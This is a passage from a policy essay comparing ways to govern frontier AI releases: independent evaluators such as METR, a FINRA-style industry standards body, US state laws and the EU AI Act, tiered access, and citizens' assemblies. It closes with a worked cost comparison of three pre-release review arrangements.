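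On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The political scientist Dave Karpf had predicted in September that an arrangement like this would fail. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) attacks Amodei's comparison of evaluators at an AI company to bank supervisors, because the evaluators have neither the law nor the threat of very large fines behind them. He also argues that if the company's own backers pay the evaluators industry salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to watch. Otherwise, they will be "little more than glorified apprentices", hoping for a job at the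 company.

His own comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit would have put at risk consulting work worth more than the audit itself. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, because Accenture helps companies adopt AI, including Anthropic's, and formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to do so.

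METR is less exposed to the problem of pay. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Karpf mentions entry-level salaries at Anthropic of around $400,000, and six evaluators at that rate would cost $2.4 million a year. METR could afford that, though not the much larger sums that companies offer to senior engineers. (Money isn't the only tie, and critics of METR also point to personal ones.)

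A better reply to Karpf is that METR has already published a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed, which a captured monitor would be unlikely to do. Giving a monitor legal power also doesn't guarantee that it will be strict. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its government supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on problems they had found.

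But METR's disagreement also supports Karpf, because it had no automatic consequences. No law obliges Anthropic to delay a release when an evaluator thinks the model has crossed a threshold, and the company could end the arrangement. Amodei does not treat voluntary access as sufficient either. He called on governments to require the same of other companies, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation. Evaluators are a good way to establish the facts, but someone with legal power still has to act on what they find.

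### A standards body for the industry

Three of the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been planning their own AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Amodei's September essay. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

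FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. It has these powers because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules after public comment, and a broker FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. If AI companies set up a similar body without such a law, a member that disliked a ruling could leave. The companies might also need a law to cooperate at all, since competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust rules. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

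Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses, titled its objection *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Cohere competes with those companies and would rather not follow their rules, but the validity of the regulatory capture charge doesn't depend on who makes it. Seats for smaller and foreign companies would meet part of the objection, but would not help people who don't use any company's models and could still be harmed by an attack.

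### What the law already requires

Some American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, which start in 2028 according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | What it adds | Can officials stop a release? |
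| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits | No |
| EU AI Act | Power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Tests by the European Commission | Yes, within the EU |

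The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition before the law took effect.

Disclosure laws can still change what a company does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, but the company's compliance framework for SB 53 covers hacking and sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so Anthropic's commitments on hacking are no longer voluntary. But the penalty is small. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in August.

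The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that lets officials take a model off the market. The European Commission can test a general-purpose model and, if it thinks this necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can defend itself before the Commission and then go to the EU's courts.

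The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so Europeans may be using a dangerous model before the Commission acts. Its power also ends at the EU's borders. If it withdrew a model that was good at hacking, an attacker elsewhere could still use that model against a European hospital, and the hospital's staff could no longer use it for defence. Withdrawing such a model would therefore protect Europeans much less than withdrawing an unsafe car.

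### Taking the decision away from developers

A government could also decide who gets each capability, instead of reviewing developers' decisions. Toh and Jain propose tiered access, which a regulator could run much as the United States controls dangerous drugs. American law sorts these drugs into five schedules with different rules for each. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) makes the final decision, but it must accept the health department's scientific and medical findings. Doctors must register with the DEA to prescribe these drugs, and any interested person can petition to move a drug to another schedule.

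This arrangement handles appeals better than any of the developers' plans. If a regulator had put exploit writing in a tier open only to organisations, an independent security researcher could petition for a change and get a reasoned reply. But the process can be slow. Campaigners petitioned in 1972 to move cannabis to a less strict schedule and did not get a final answer from the courts until 1994. OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's ability within weeks, so a regulator that took a year to reclassify a capability would often be restricting something attackers already had.

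A regulator would also have to decide whether only to limit who may have a capability or also to require developers to supply it. If it only limits access, a developer can still refuse a hospital that the regulator would allow. Requiring developers to supply every qualified hospital would address Schneier's complaint that a private company decides which systems get protection first. But it would also force companies to sell something they might prefer to withhold, so it would need a stronger justification.

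Someone must still decide how much risk is too much. One proposal is to give that decision to a citizens' assembly, a group that organisers choose by lottery to resemble the population. Members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and vote. In the power-grid example, one assessor would accept up to a 1% chance of a long blackout and the other up to about 3.3%. An assembly would set the limit, and release would be allowed only if the experts' estimate of 2% was within it.

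Experts already work this way with nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Engineers calculate whether a plant meets it, using decades of data on pumps and valves. Estimates of the risk from AI are less certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, biosecurity experts raised their estimate of the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed more capable models. If an assembly had set a limit of 1% a year, the first estimate would have been below it and the second above it. The assembly would therefore also have to decide what happens when the estimates are uncertain, for example whether a developer must show that a model is below the limit or a regulator must show that it is above.

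Nobody seems to have used an assembly to set a threshold for releasing a dangerous AI capability, but assemblies have discussed AI, and one exercise called for a fairly similar judgement. In 2019 two citizens' juries in England, with 18 members each, spent five days considering when an AI system should explain its decisions if this would make it less accurate. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important for hiring and criminal justice. They gave reasons that others could examine.

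Later exercises covered broader questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. Participants contributed online rather than meeting as an assembly, and they had no say over whether anyone released a model. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to give non-binding advice on European AI policy.

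The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies more power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she argues that the people outside an assembly would have to defer blindly to a few members whom they did not choose, can't remove, and may disagree with. Her objection resembles Estlund's question to the expert, and an assembly that replies that it heard the evidence answers no better than an expert who claims to know best. Ireland avoided this problem over abortion because its assembly of 99 citizens recommended a change in 2017, but parliament and then the voters made the decision. A legislature could likewise ask an assembly to recommend a limit on risk and then vote on it. It would not need a new assembly for each model, so the slow pace would do less harm than in drug scheduling. Secrecy would be harder to deal with, because members without security clearance could not see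 the NSA's tests.

### One model under three arrangements

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can break into well-defended networks and plans to release it publicly, with safeguards, 30 days later. A trick unknown to the developer gets past the safeguards, as one did with Fable 5. Government testers need 40 days to find the trick, and the developer needs another 20 to block it.

Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days under OpenAI's plan. Suppose that under Anthropic's plan, the independent evaluator reports on day 60 and the agency, which has to go to court, gets an emergency order on day 70. The third arrangement is a licence of the kind Microsoft proposed.

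| | OpenAI's CAISI | Anthropic's agency | A licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 30 | CAISI has missed its deadline; the developer releases the model | The developer releases the model | The developer waits |
| Day 40 | CAISI reports the trick and recommends withdrawal | The evaluator is still working | The regulator finds the trick and refuses |
| What happens next | The developer withdraws the model at once, or leaves it out until the repair on day 60 | A court restricts the model on day 70 | The developer repairs the model and applies again |
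| Days with the flawed model in public use | 10 or 30 | 40 | 0 |

The licence looks best here only because the model has a flaw. If the model had none, the developer could release it on day 30 under the first two arrangements but would have to wait until day 40 for a licence.

Suppose one such model in five has a serious flaw. Each day after release, a flawed model does $20 million more harm than good, and a sound one does $10 million of good. Anthropic's arrangement then costs an average of $160 million per model in harm from flawed releases. OpenAI's costs $40 million if developers always withdraw a model when CAISI recommends it, and $120 million if they never do. The licence costs $80 million in lost benefits, because the four in five models that are sound come out ten days late. OpenAI's plan is therefore better than the licence only if developers follow CAISI's advice more than half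 the time. Whether they do depends on whether they put safety before gain, which the plan was supposed to make less important.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the order. If the threat of fines and a ban on their next model made developers search harder for flaws, so that only one model in ten had one, Anthropic's arrangement would cost $80 million, the same as the licence. If the licensing body took 90 days instead of 40, the licence would cost $480 million and be the worst of the three. But if a flawed model did $200 million of harm a day, the 40-day licence would be by far the cheapest, even if every developer obeyed CAISI immediately.

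The figures hold only if the developer can withdraw the model. If the developer had published the weights on day 30, CAISI's recommendation on day 40 and the court's order on day 70 would have come too late to withdraw it. Only the licence would have prevented the release. A legislature could therefore require permission to publish the weights of such a model and accept a lighter check for one that stays on the developer's servers.
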